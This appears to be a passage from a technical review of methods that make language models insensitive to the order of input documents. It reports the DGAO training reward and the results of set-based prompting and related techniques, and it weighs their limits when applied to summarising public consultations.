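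| | Shuffled copies | 10.0 | 77.1 | 68.0 |
| | DGAO | 15.2 | 70.6 | 51.1 |

Training on shuffled copies usually made the answers more consistent but less accurate. Chu and colleagues conclude that the model learned to repeat wrong answers. Repeating the training data may be as much to blame as shuffling it. When Liu and colleagues trained a decision model four times on the same data, it was less accurate on average and less stable with a fixed order than with a new order each time.

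DGAO improved accuracy by 0.05 to 3.8 points in all 15 combinations of three small models and five datasets. It improved consistency in 14 of them, by at most 3.5 points. The benefit also held for inputs longer than those in training. With 32 documents instead of five, Llama-3.2-3B scored 63.9% after DGAO and 60.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. These gains are useful but modest, and the models are still far from order-invariant.

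Chu and colleagues designed DGAO to reward stability as well as accuracy. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the credit for an answer is

α × (accuracy over its eight orders − batch average) + (1 − α) × (reward − accuracy over its eight orders)

before a final rescaling. In the main tests α was 0.5. At that value the accuracy over the eight orders cancels out, leaving half of (reward − batch average). A correct answer therefore earns the same credit whether the model was right in all eight orders or only in one. The training still encourages stability indirectly, because a model earns the most by being right every time. Stability gets extra credit only when α is above 0.5. On SearchQA, raising α to 0.8 increased consistency from 84.7% to 87.5% but lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 59.8%.

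### What carries over to summaries

McIlroy-Young and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a doctor who relies on a model's summary of medical papers, but the only summary they show is of a single Wikipedia article about the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore. The article was 6,018 tokens long, which was too long for Llama-2-7B, and the model produced garbled text from the ordinary prompt. When the method placed the sections in parallel, the highest position number depended on the length of the longest section rather than the whole article, and the model wrote a readable summary. The researchers did not score the summary, and the sections of one article are not a collection of interchangeable documents.

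Wang and colleagues tested judging, question answering, mathematics and molecule design. Chu, Liu, Cheng and their colleagues used tasks with known answers. None of these studies measured whether a summary covers its sources evenly, so the accuracy losses above may not apply to summaries. Choosing one of several short options needs little comparison between them, which may be why tree attention did not reduce accuracy on that task. PINE looks better suited to summaries because it lets documents attend to one another, but its accuracy fell slightly when it was given 20 documents instead of 10, and consultations can have thousands of comments.

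The methods with a guarantee also need the start and end of each item to be identified in advance, which set-based prompting does with special markers. Hotel reviews from a database come with clear boundaries, but text that a user pastes into a chatbot may not. Someone also has to decide which items are interchangeable, since separating the speeches in a debate would make the model process each reply without the remark it answers. DGAO needs the boundaries only during training and afterwards accepts ordinary prompts, but it comes without a guarantee. All these methods require access to the model's internals, so customers of most commercial services can't apply them.

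An invariant model can still treat documents unequally. In the example with three documents, the short document B ends 41 positions before the question, while the long document C ends directly before it. If the model's position encoding favours nearby text, set-based prompting could give long documents an advantage in every order. Nobody seems to have tested this, but such an advantage would matter in a public consultation, where organisations tend to write more than residents.

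A model that gives the same answer in every order can still be wrong. After distillation, LLaVA did so on 99% of the questions in a test of describing faces, up from 21%, but only 18% of its answers were right, compared with the original model's average of 26%. An invariant summariser could likewise leave out the same minority view every time. Comparing summaries from different orders would no longer reveal the omission, so someone would have to check the summary against the documents.
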